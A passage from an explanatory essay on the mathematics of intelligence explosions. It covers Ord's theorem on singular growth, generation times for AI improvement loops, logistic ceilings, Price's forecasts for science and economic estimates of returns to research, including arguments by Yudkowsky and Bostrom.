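| 3 | 42 | Year 3 | Year 1.75 |
| 4 | 1,806 | Year 4 | Year 1.875 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | Year 5 | Year 1.94 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | Year 2 |

Each level is roughly the square of the one before, so the number of digits about doubles every turn. If each turn takes one year, the level after ten years has 209 digits and is still finite.

Growth in steps is slower than continuous growth because gains compound less often. Money that earns 100 per cent a year grows to 2 times its starting value with yearly compounding, 2.6 times with monthly compounding and 2.7 times with continuous compounding. If a level A starts at 1 and its yearly gain is A² instead, it reaches 2 after a year with one yearly step, 6.9 with twelve monthly steps and infinity with continuous feedback. Assuming instant feedback is therefore much riskier for super-exponential growth than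 for exponential growth.

Ord's theorem gives two conditions for capability to become infinite at a definite date, and growth must meet both. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and capability must rise without bound as the turns continue. (The first condition resembles the integral test for smooth curves, with turns of the loop in place of small steps in capability.)

A singularity requires the turns to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Suppose the first turn takes a year and each generation of machines needs the same amount of work. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the turns last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. About 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years, but their total length grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the times add up to about 1.6 years and a singularity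 is possible. Ord credits Moravec with noticing this difference.

The second condition fails in Chalmers's series of halving gains, because their total has a ceiling no matter how quickly the generations follow one another. It holds if the gains shrink more slowly, as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord compares two processes to show this, and adding numbers shows how little about speed can be inferred from the theorem. In the first process, the nth turn takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability goes from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, just after the second year, a number with 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds 1/n to capability. Capability is about 3 after two years and 70 after fifty, when each turn would take a tiny fraction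 of the time light needs to cross an atom. It becomes infinite after about a century.

Ord concludes that singular growth, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, depends more on shortening each turn of the loop than on increasing the gain per turn. That is correct, but if the turns stop shortening at some realistic minimum, the gain per turn largely determines how capable the system becomes before they reach it.

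A fixed delay keeps capability finite at every date, even if laboratories start on the next system before they finish the last. Ord also considers a smooth equation with a delay, A'(t) = f(A(t − T)), in which progress today depends on capability T years ago. If T is one year, progress over the coming year depends only on capability over the past year. Since that was finite, capability at the end of the coming year will be finite too, and the same reasoning applies to every year after that. Capability can become infinite in finite time only if the delay shrinks fast enough.

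### How long real turns take

AI can improve its successors in several ways, each with a different generation time. Ord roughly estimates decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the process that prints the finest circuits on chips), months for better pretraining, and seconds for better scaffolds. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory.

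| What AI improves | What must happen before the gain returns | Time for one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Engineers develop new machines, and factories install them and make chips with them | Decades |
| Chip design | An existing factory makes the new chips, and data centres install them | Shorter than for new equipment, longer than for a training run |
| Pretraining | A laboratory trains a new model from scratch | Months |
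| Post-training | A laboratory trains an existing model further | Usually shorter than pretraining |
| Scaffold | The model runs with its new software | Seconds |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill sort these into three loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design work of companies such as NVIDIA (chips), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (lithography machines). In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips. Davidson and his coauthors expect the software loop to have the shortest delays, because it only requires training new models, and the chip production loop the longest, because it requires building new factories. This order makes sense for a new chip that an existing factory can make, but not for a new generation of lithography machines,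 which Ord estimates takes decades, longer than building another factory of a known type.

Ord doubts that the scaffold loop will dominate, even though it could run thousands of times a day, because a scaffold accounts for only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold might find better ways to divide up a task or check its answers, but the model itself stays the same. Once it has found the best scaffold it can write, further rewrites add almost nothing. The improved scaffold might help researchers plan a better pretraining run, but that gain would come only when the run finished months later.

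The slow stages also limit the loop. Suppose developing a new model takes 100 days, 60 for research and programming and 40 for training. If AI does the research and programming ten times faster, a turn takes 46 days. If it does them a thousand times faster, a turn still takes just over 40. Only shorter training can bring the total below 40 days, and faster research shortens training only if it leads to ways to train a model with less computation or on better hardware.

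Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, examines how retraining affects the pace of progress once AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson's theoretical analysis suggests that if progress would accelerate without retraining, it would still do so with retraining, but more slowly. A spreadsheet model gives a rough estimate of the delay. If training runs initially last 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in all but very extreme cases. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long, and usually more than seven months.

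Davidson calls this a rough note and is less confident than usual in its methods. The spreadsheet also gives longer delays than his theoretical analysis, which assumes that laboratories will already have shortened their training runs by the time the explosion begins. Neither result conflicts with Ord's theorem, because progress can speed up for a long time without approaching infinity at any finite date, as the table of squares shows for turns of a fixed length.

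That table also shows why a falling doubling time is poor evidence for a singularity. With one-year turns, the average doubling time is 12 months in the first year, then 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. It approaches zero because each turn contains more doublings, even though the generation time never changes. Judging how likely a singularity is would require data on the generation time itself. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report it, especially for pretraining and for post-training on problems with checkable answers.

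### Delay and the threshold for amplification

A delay of a given length slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. For example, if growth is exponential and improvements take six months to affect further research, a loop that would double capability every 6.9 years with instant feedback doubles it every 7.3 years instead. With the same delay, the doubling time of a much faster loop rises from 25 days to 95.

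Burtsev finds a similar pattern in his model of AI research. The threshold for amplification is a reproduction number of 1 whatever the delay, because each improvement leads to the same amount of further improvement whether that takes a week or a year. The delay does affect how fast gains can amplify, just as a disease that passes from person to person in three days spreads faster than one with the same reproduction number that takes three weeks.

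Burtsev shows that a small gain over the expected path can grow at a rate of at most (ln R)/τ when the reproduction number R is above 1 and the delay is τ years. With R = 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the gain grows by at most 20 per cent every six months, or 44 per cent a year. Adding researchers or chips can bring the rate closer to this limit but cannot raise it further unless they also increase R or shorten the delay. With the same R, cutting the delay to three months would let the gain slightly more than double each year.

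Even so, a six-month delay in the feedback does not guarantee six months of warning between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Burtsev's scenarios measure capability on a scale from 0 to 1, where AGI is 0.5, superintelligence is 0.8, and 1 is the limit of current research methods. Progress from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, but 0.45 years in the scenario with the strongest feedback. In that scenario, when capability passes 0.8, the feedback is still coming from systems just below 0.5. Burtsev chose half a year as a plausible delay and picked the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, so the scenario shows only that such a jump is possible in his equations.

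Burtsev also considers improvements that spread between laboratories. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own, so gains inside either would die out. If each improvement also produces 0.3 of an equal improvement at the other laboratory, the combined number is 1.1 and gains grow across the pair. A turn of the loop may take longer when it passes through both laboratories, since one has to learn what the other has done and adapt it.

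He assumes a delay of 0.3 years for laboratories that share little, 0.5 years for an open group and 1 year for rival blocs of countries. The blocs put in 50% more effort than the open group and reach AGI sooner, after 9.0 years compared with 9.8. But they then take 4.4 years to reach superintelligence, compared with 2.8 for the open group. The two scenarios also differ in how strongly the participants influence one another, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much of this difference the delay causes.

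### Growth with a minimum generation time

Once the generation time reaches its minimum, the shape of the curve depends only on how much each turn adds. Growth is linear if each turn adds a fixed amount and exponential if it adds a fixed percentage. Ord finds a fixed percentage quite plausible. In that case, growth would accelerate while the turns get shorter and then settle into a fast exponential.

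Such exponential growth could be very fast. If each turn took the 40-day minimum from the training example and raised capability by 10 per cent, capability would grow 2.4-fold in a year. If each turn doubled capability, it would grow about 560-fold in a year.

Ord gives an even simpler case, in which AI makes all AI research run ten times as fast and changes nothing else. If capability would have followed the curve A(t) with human researchers alone, it now follows A(10t). An exponential curve stays exponential, so its growth rate doesn't keep rising and there is no singularity, but each year brings a decade of progress at the old pace. If a government took two years to pass a law on AI, the systems would by then have advanced as much as they would have in twenty years at the old pace.

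## Where growth levels off

A minimum generation time limits how fast capability can grow, but not how high. A loop that doubles capability every 40 days will go on doubling it for ever unless something weakens the feedback as capability rises. The simplest equation with that property is the logistic equation,

A' = kA(1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. Multiplying out the bracket gives A' = kA − (k/K)A². The term kA is the positive feedback of exponential growth. The term (k/K)A² is negative feedback, and because it grows with the square of A, it starts out negligible and catches up. When capability is 1 per cent of K, the negative term cancels 1 per cent of the yearly gain. Halfway to K it cancels half, and at K it cancels everything and growth stops.

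The percentage growth rate therefore falls from nearly k at the start to zero at the ceiling. The yearly gain is this rate times the level, so it rises until A reaches K/2, half the ceiling, and then shrinks. A plot of capability against time is S-shaped. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the negative term might represent either a system running out of room for improvement as it approaches some kind of perfection, or the strain of its own size and complexity, which could stop it long before it was perfect.

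### Why early growth looks the same under any ceiling

If A starts at 1, the solution of the logistic equation is

A = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−kt))

The table sets k at 0.1 and compares two ceilings with no ceiling at all.

| Year | No ceiling | K = 1,000 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 46 | 100 | 91 | 50 |
| 69 | 1,000 | 500 | 91 |
| 92 | 10,000 | 909 | 99 |

In year 23, after tenfold growth, the lowest of the three curves is only 8 per cent below the highest. A real observer would find the curves even harder to tell apart, because they would also have to estimate k from the same data. A pure exponential that grows at 9.6 per cent a year instead of 10 stays within 2.6 per cent of the K = 100 curve for the whole 23 years. Few measurements of technology, and none of intelligence, are accurate enough to detect a difference that small.

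A long exponential record is thus poor evidence that growth will continue, since a process that is about to level off can leave the same record. The common reply that nothing grows for ever doesn't help predict when growth will level off either, because it is true whether the ceiling is 100 or a billion. In the table, each tenfold increase in the ceiling delays the midpoint by 23 years, the time the exponential takes to grow tenfold. A forecaster who underestimates the ceiling by a factor of a thousand will therefore expect the midpoint 69 years too early. If capability doubled every 40 days, the error would be only about 400 days.

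### Price's forecast for science

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price thought that science was on an S-curve. Ekers (2010), in *Big and Small*, says Price came to the subject when he kept a full set of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* from 1665 to 1850 at his home while his college in Singapore built its library. He noticed that the stacks of volumes grew exponentially.

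Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, reported that the number of scientists and the number of papers had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, which made science nearly a million times larger. He explained this growth as the result of existing science leading to new science. The average paper received one new citation a year, and each new paper cited about 12 earlier ones, so every 12 papers in the archive led to roughly one more each year, a positive feedback with a growth rate of about 8 per cent a year.

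Such growth could not last, because the number of scientists was rising much faster than the number of people. Suppose one person in a thousand is a scientist. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and the population every 50, everybody will be a scientist in a little over two centuries. Price believed saturation had already begun. In the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries, the growth of scientific literature and manpower had fallen further behind the old trend since about 1950.

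Price also claimed that the passage from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling periods, whatever the size or nature of the ceiling. He concluded that the old pattern would break down 30 to 45 years after 1950. On a logistic curve, three doubling periods is roughly the time it takes to grow from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it. Growing from a tenth to nine tenths takes more than six, which for science means 63 to 95 years. Both periods begin when the growing quantity reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and an observer who does not know the ceiling cannot tell when that happens. A shortfall like the one Price saw after 1950 could also have another cause.

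Price's most famous remark, in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, was that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. Under steady exponential growth, this is true at every moment, not just when he wrote. If the number of new scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for another 45 after starting work, seven eighths of all scientists so far are alive, whether the year is 1760 or 1960. The proportion would begin to fall only as science levelled off.

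Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, tested the forecast with four databases of publications, the longest running from the seventeenth century to 2018. The accumulated number of publications grew by 4.1 per cent a year, doubling every 17.3 years. A single exponential curve fitted better than a single logistic curve for all publications together and for the life sciences, but slightly worse for the physical and technical sciences. Both curves fitted far worse than models of exponential growth in which the rate changes at several dates. The researchers connect these changes with events such as industrialization and the Second World War.

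So the world's output of papers had not levelled off more than twenty years after the last date that Price's reasoning allowed. However, he had expected developing countries to keep the world total doubling while the leading countries slowed, which makes his forecast much harder to refute. New participants like these can raise the ceiling, so it is hard to locate even for something as easy to count as scientific papers.

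### Stacked S-curves

According to Ekers, Price thought three things could happen when a field reaches its ceiling: progress may become chaotic, the field may die out, or a reorganization or a change of technology may start a new period of exponential growth. Kurzweil uses the third possibility to answer arguments about ceilings. He says that every method of doing something follows an S-curve and then gives way to another method with its own S-curve, and that together these curves produce exponential growth. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and maintain the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios, and computing moved on to them.

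Particle accelerators are an even clearer example. From 1930, each type of accelerator raised its beam energy exponentially up to a limit, and then physicists introduced another type. Ekers notes that the energies rose ten-billionfold in 60 years, and that a line drawn over the tops of the separate curves is itself exponential. According to Sandberg's summary, Meyer and Vallee (1975) argued in *The dynamics of long-term growth* that growth in fields such as power, speed and typesetting had been faster than exponential and probably hyperbolic (the kind of curve that reaches infinity at a definite date), although each technology followed a logistic curve. They expected some gentle form of regulation or a catastrophe to end this growth before it became infinite.

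The shape of a stack of S-curves depends on when the new curves arrive and how far each one raises the ceiling. Suppose each technology has ten times the ceiling of the last. If a new one arrives every 20 years, the stack grows exponentially. If the gaps keep halving, from 20 years to 10 to 5, it approaches infinity as the total time nears 40 years. If they keep doubling, from 20 years to 40 to 80, it grows more slowly than any exponential. So we cannot tell which shape growth will take next just from knowing that past technologies followed one another.

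Studying only the technologies that are still thriving also introduces selection bias. Ekers draws what he calls a rather simplified conclusion, that fields which failed to maintain exponential growth have died out and active ones are all still growing exponentially. If that is even partly right, anyone who looks at today's thriving technologies will find a long series of S-curves behind each one, because the technologies that stopped growing have been left out. Accelerators were an example of sustained growth, but Shiltsev (2014) writes in *High-energy Particle Colliders* that progress in colliders, which are accelerators that collide two beams, "has slowed down considerably", after their size and cost had grown by several orders of magnitude along with their energy.

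Price described how science outgrew what an individual could afford and moved to institutes, then to national facilities and finally to international ones. Ekers observes that each step removed a ceiling on resources. The rising cost of facilities points to a limit on this process, because once the whole world is funding one machine, there is no larger group to share the cost.

A new curve can begin only if a method with a higher ceiling exists, somebody finds it, and somebody funds its development while it still performs worse than the mature method. Kurzweil explains the funding well, because investors look for alternatives when an old technology is running out. He partly explains the search, because each generation of tools helps to find the next. Neither point guarantees that a better method exists. In the singularity loop, AI systems would do much of the searching, but if the ceiling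 limits AI itself, they would stop getting better at it. They could keep searching at a steady pace instead of an accelerating one, and growth would pause until they found a better method.

### What could set the ceiling

Ord distinguishes several limits at which an intelligence explosion might stop. The table lists most of them, plus the speed of light, and describes what might allow growth to continue past each one.

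| Ceiling | Why growth might stop there | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The first self-improving AI | It may have limitations that its improvements never remove | A different starting system |
| Training data | People never put much of what they know into words, and records leave out context | New data from experiments and practice |
| Current algorithms | Even the best neural network may fall far short of the best use of its compute | Another kind of learning system |
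| Silicon | Even the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | Another kind of hardware |
| Physical limits of computation | A given amount of matter and energy can store and process only so much | More matter and energy |
| Speed of light | Expansion can reach only so much matter by a given date | Nothing known |
| Intelligence itself | Some questions need experiments, and some have no predictable answer | Nothing |

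A new S-curve could lift the first four ceilings, and these are also the ones that growth is likely to meet first. Unfortunately, they are the hardest to put a number on. No formula gives the best performance of a neural network or the amount that a machine can learn from existing text. A data ceiling might also be uneven. Ord suggests that AI may keep improving where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, and reach a plateau where nobody has a clean way to grade the work. (Chips and data can also run short long before any ceiling on the technology, but a shortage of inputs is a different obstacle.)

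Landauer's limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A data-centre chip of about 2025 draws roughly 1,000 watts and performs some 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation uses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 170 million times the minimum for one bit, but the real gap is smaller because each operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 170,000 times the minimum energy. Closing that gap would take between 17 and 18 doublings of efficiency, or about 35 years at one doubling every two years.

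Silicon chips will probably fall short of Landauer's limit, because wires and switches also waste energy. But the limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that kept its intermediate results and ran its steps backwards could in principle use less energy, though nobody has built a useful one.

The ultimate limit on storage is much further away. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which follows from the physics of entropy and allows about 10⁴³ bits in a system with a mass of 1 kilogram and a size of 1 metre. A 30-terabyte hard disk weighs less than a kilogram and holds 2.4 × 10¹⁴ bits. The limit is about 4 × 10²⁸ times higher, or 95 doublings away. Sandberg reasonably concludes that bounds this loose rule out infinite storage and little else. They don't help determine whether growth will stop at ten times the human level or a million times.

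The speed of light limits the pace of growth more than its level. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so a civilization that spreads beyond the Sun has an enormous amount of matter and energy to collect. But even if it expands in every direction at the speed of light, it fills a sphere whose volume rises with the cube of time. That volume grows by 3 per cent a year after 100 years and by 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000, so exponential growth could not continue at its old rate for long. Cubic growth corresponds to an exponent m of 2/3 in the growth equation.

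Even unlimited hardware would not make every problem solvable. Ord points out that a perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game that was stacked against it. In chaotic systems, extra ability can improve forecasts only slightly. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 20 days.

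Sandberg considers the possibility, without claiming it is true, that the universe contains a finite number of useful facts about nature. These would become harder to find as fewer remained, so knowledge would follow the logistic equation and eventually level off. The singularity would then be the midpoint of the curve, a brief transition between a society with almost no technology and one with nearly all possible technology. Researchers have fitted curves to lists of milestones to determine whether history is already near such a midpoint, but they have reached opposite answers from the same data.

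### From human speed to the ceiling

A process that grows faster than exponentially gives less warning of its ceiling than a logistic curve does. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the beginning, so a careful observer has at least a faint signal to look for. Now take the growth equation with m = 1.5 and add a ceiling in the same way:

A' = kA^1.5(1 − A/K)

The percentage growth rate keeps rising until capability, A, reaches a third of the ceiling, K. With k = 0.1, a starting level of 1 and a ceiling of a million, the rate rises for nearly 20 years before it starts to fall. Capability reaches 99 per cent of the ceiling about three weeks later.

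The three-week figure depends on instant feedback, and a minimum generation time would lengthen it. Ord combines the two limits to describe an intelligence explosion in four phases. At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over the work. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

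Suppose people double capability once a year, and the ceiling is about a million times the starting level. After three years AI begins to speed up research, and each doubling then takes 30 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of 40 days.

| Phase | How long it lasts | Capability at the end, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | 3 years | 8 |
| Acceleration | 2.1 years | About 500 |
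| Machine-speed exponential, up to the midpoint | 1.2 years | About 500,000 |
| Levelling off, to within 1 per cent of the ceiling | 9 months | About a million |

The growth rate rises only during the acceleration, which accounts for six of the doublings. Most of the growth comes afterwards, at a constant or falling rate. People working alone would have needed 20 years to reach the midpoint, compared with a little over six here.

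Ord's sequence depends on a high ceiling and on each turn of the loop improving capability by a constant factor, though he allows that other patterns are possible. If the ceiling in the illustration were 100 times the starting level instead of a million times, growth would begin to level off while research was still speeding up, and would never reach the machine-speed exponential.

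## From intelligence to technology: the returns to research

The gain from each turn of the loop depends first on how much new technology a given amount of thinking produces. Economists have studied a closely related question for decades, namely how much faster technology improves when a country or an industry puts more people to work on research.

### Jones's equation

Most of this work uses an equation from the 1995 paper in which Charles Jones linked technology to a growing population:

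A' = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

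A'/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, technology follows the growth equation A' = kA^m, with m = 1 − β. Each doubling of technology divides its growth rate by 2^β, so growth slows whenever β is positive. If technology starts out growing at 2 per cent a year, exponential growth would multiply it by 7.4 in a century. With β = 0.5, it only quadruples, and its growth rate falls to 1 per cent a year. With β = 3.1, it doesn't quite double, and its growth rate falls below 0.3 per cent.

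Adding researchers can offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If L doubles once and then stays constant, the growth rate of technology jumps by a factor of 2^λ. It then declines as technology improves, returning to its old value after A has doubled λ/β times. This ratio, r = λ/β, is called the return ratio. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is 2, so one doubling of research effort offsets the slowdown from two doublings of technology. If the number of researchers keeps doubling every ten years, technology eventually doubles every five.

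A return ratio of 1 is the threshold for acceleration if AI does the research and the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to A. The factor L^λ then contributes A^λ, and the growth exponent m becomes 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or r is above 1. The ratio doesn't determine how strong the acceleration is, however. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, m is 1.5; if λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is still 2 but m is only 1.1. (Ord uses the letter r for the growth exponent, so his r and the return ratio are different numbers.)

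The threshold also depends on which feedback loop is modelled. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe an economy that reinvests its output in capital and uses that capital to do research. Growth reaches infinity in finite time if r + α exceeds 1, where α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. If α is a third, r needs to exceed only two thirds.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

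The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The paper calculates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher pay is not counted as more research. If constant research effort produced constant percentage growth, research productivity would not change.

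Research productivity fell in nearly every case. Doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, which makes research productivity 41 times lower. Pharmaceutical research effort rose ninefold from 1970, but the yearly number of new drugs less than doubled, so productivity fell by a factor of about five. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled after 1960, while research effort to improve yields grew more than twentyfold for some of these crops. According to the economics blog Nintil, a follow-up study by Böing and Hünermund (2020) found the same pattern outside the United States.

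These declines show that β is positive, but r could still be above or below 1. In chips, the clearest example, research effort rose 18-fold over about four decades, or 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. The return ratio is therefore about 5, one of the highest in this literature and far above the threshold, even though each new doubling took more people than the last. In the same paper, Bloom and his coauthors estimate β at 3.1 for the whole US economy if λ is 1, which puts r at about 0.32, one of the lowest ratios in the literature. At that ratio, doubling research effort raises productivity by only 25 per cent.

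Several criticisms concern the count of researchers. Many kinds of research contribute to any one technology. Bloom and his coauthors left out the falling price of light, for example, because they could not work out how much research on generators, bulbs and LEDs to include. The wage adjustment is also a problem because it uses the earnings of men with at least four years of college, and the graduates of 1949 were a much more select group than those of 2015. If a growing field has to recruit less able people, the count overstates how much research effort has grown, and the true return ratio is higher than the estimate.

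Erdil and colleagues make a more basic criticism. They fitted Jones's equation to the same data on US productivity from 1948 to 2014 and got a similar return ratio, about 0.25, but they could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on growth. Their test gave a p-value of 0.13, so if λ were 0, a connection at least this strong would still turn up by chance about one time in eight. The estimate is uncertain partly because researchers and productivity rose together so smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, that 66 yearly observations carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would.

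The data barely support an r of 0.3 for the US economy, so anyone who accepts that value is relying on a prior belief that these researchers drove the growth. Almost everyone believes that research affects productivity, so the evidence is more likely weak because spending divided by wages is a poor measure of the research that matters, and because the effects of research are spread over many years.

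### Returns in software

Software is a closer match for AI research than crops or drugs. Erdil and his coauthors measured software progress by efficiency, meaning how much less computation a program needs to do the same job. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They measured output by converting Stockfish's chess rating into efficiency, with about 100 rating points counting as a doubling. They measured input by the number of tests the project's testing network completed each day.

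This gave a return ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The evidence that the input mattered was much stronger, with a p-value of 0.004, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an r of 1. It also measures only the return to running more tests, which mostly takes computers, and not the return to a larger or cleverer team.

For each of four other fields, they had only the average rate of progress over a period of years. They measured research effort by counting the authors who published on the subject, then combined both figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β. The table gives their results. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Sample efficiency is how little practice a program needs to learn a task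 by trial and error.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Return ratio (median) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Sample efficiency | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Every median is above 1, but the whole range is above 1 only for SAT solvers, and that estimate rests on the weakest data. Its two-year doubling time comes from combining Moore's law, which has a two-year doubling, with a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. The counts of authors are also uncertain. If the number of relevant researchers had grown twice as fast as estimated from publication records, each return ratio would be roughly half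 as large.

Some of the measured progress may have come from growth in computing power, which nobody counted. A researcher with ten times the computing power can try out far more ideas, so dividing all the progress by the growth in authors credits researchers with gains that came from better computing. Rapid progress in a field also attracts researchers, and Erdil and his coauthors acknowledge that this reverse causation could bias the estimate in either direction.

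Later work draws heavily on these figures. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses them to set the return ratio for software at 1.25, with about a factor of ten of uncertainty in how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) also use them to argue that r may well exceed 1 for AI software, though they describe the evidence as limited. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, choose a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. These judgements are useful, but they do not independently confirm one another because they rely on much of the same evidence.

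More recently, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return ratio directly for AI algorithms at about 1. They took algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, and based the figure for effort on the growth of staff and chips at the leading companies. The result is sensitive to both figures. They cite other estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale to tenfold a year for all stages of development combined. If research effort triples every year, these give return ratios of 0.8 and 2.1.

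The method has also misled people before. Dividing the output's growth rate by the input's gives the right answer only once both have settled into steady growth. For Stockfish, it gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the more careful estimate. Cunningham and his coauthors think the approximation is reasonable for AI because algorithmic progress has been fairly steady, but they don't expect that to last if AI starts to accelerate its own development.

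### What a range around 1 leaves open

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that if AI does the research, growth could become hyperbolic when r is above 1 but would gradually slow when r is below 1. The range of r for computer vision includes values above and below 1. In the next table, AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, λ is 1, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

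| Return ratio | Time for the first thousandfold gain | Time for the next thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (bottom of the range) | 22 years | 98 years |
| 1 (threshold) | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1.44 (median) | 4.6 years | 7 months |
| 2.42 (top of the range) | 2.9 years | 18 days |

A slightly more precise estimate would help little unless it moved the whole range to one side of 1. Even the lowest row, where the feedback fades, includes a thousandfold improvement within a generation. At the top of the range, a minimum generation time or a ceiling would probably stop growth before it completed the second thousandfold gain.

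The table also assumes that r stays constant, which there is little reason to expect. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so β could rise as a field matures. Cunningham and his coauthors give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If today's kernels reach 50 per cent of the best possible efficiency, their efficiency can double only once more, however high the returns were until then. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. An r above 1 today would show that AI progress could start to accelerate, but not how long the acceleration could last.

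### The case for high returns

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) looks for evidence about returns in human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over several million years. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection should have stopped enlarging it once the benefit of extra tissue no longer outweighed the energy it used. There is also no sign that each successive improvement took vastly more time. Yudkowsky concludes that the returns to better minds did not diminish sharply over this range. Evolution produced these improvements without feedback, because smarter apes did not make natural selection any better at improving brains. A mind that could redesign itself would have the same returns and also benefit from feedback.

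He also compares people with chimpanzees. The difference between the two brains is modest in size and in the number of genes involved, but only humans have built computers. If a small improvement in mental design can have such large effects, the usual economic data, in which every researcher has a human brain, might not show most of what intelligence can do.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that returns collapse just above the level of an ape, but it is weaker evidence about returns above the human level. Selection rewards animals for outwitting their rivals, so it can keep enlarging brains even if each gram of brain adds less ability than the last, because even a small advantage over rivals helps. The comparison with chimpanzees also mixes up individual intelligence with the ability to build on what others have learned. People with brains much like ours lived for more than 100,000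 years before anyone farmed. Much of the gap between a spear and a computer comes from language, larger populations and accumulated knowledge, and AI systems already have access to a great deal of that knowledge.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as optimisation power, the amount and quality of design effort applied to it, divided by recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. If the system supplies its own design effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster. Bostrom thought a slow transition to superintelligence unlikely, partly because a machine near the human level might improve a great deal just by reading a whole library or moving to more hardware.

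Bostrom's ratio is close to a definition, so all the evidence has to come from estimates of its two terms. Jones's equation has the same form if L^λ is the optimisation power and A^(β−1)/δ is the recalcitrance. Recalcitrance then rises with A only if β is above 1. If β is between 0 and 1, each additional unit of technology takes less effort than the last, while each additional per cent takes more. Chips fall into this range, with β at about 0.2 if λ is 1. They could therefore be getting easier to improve when progress is measured in transistors added, but harder when it is measured in doublings.

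### Thorstad's objection

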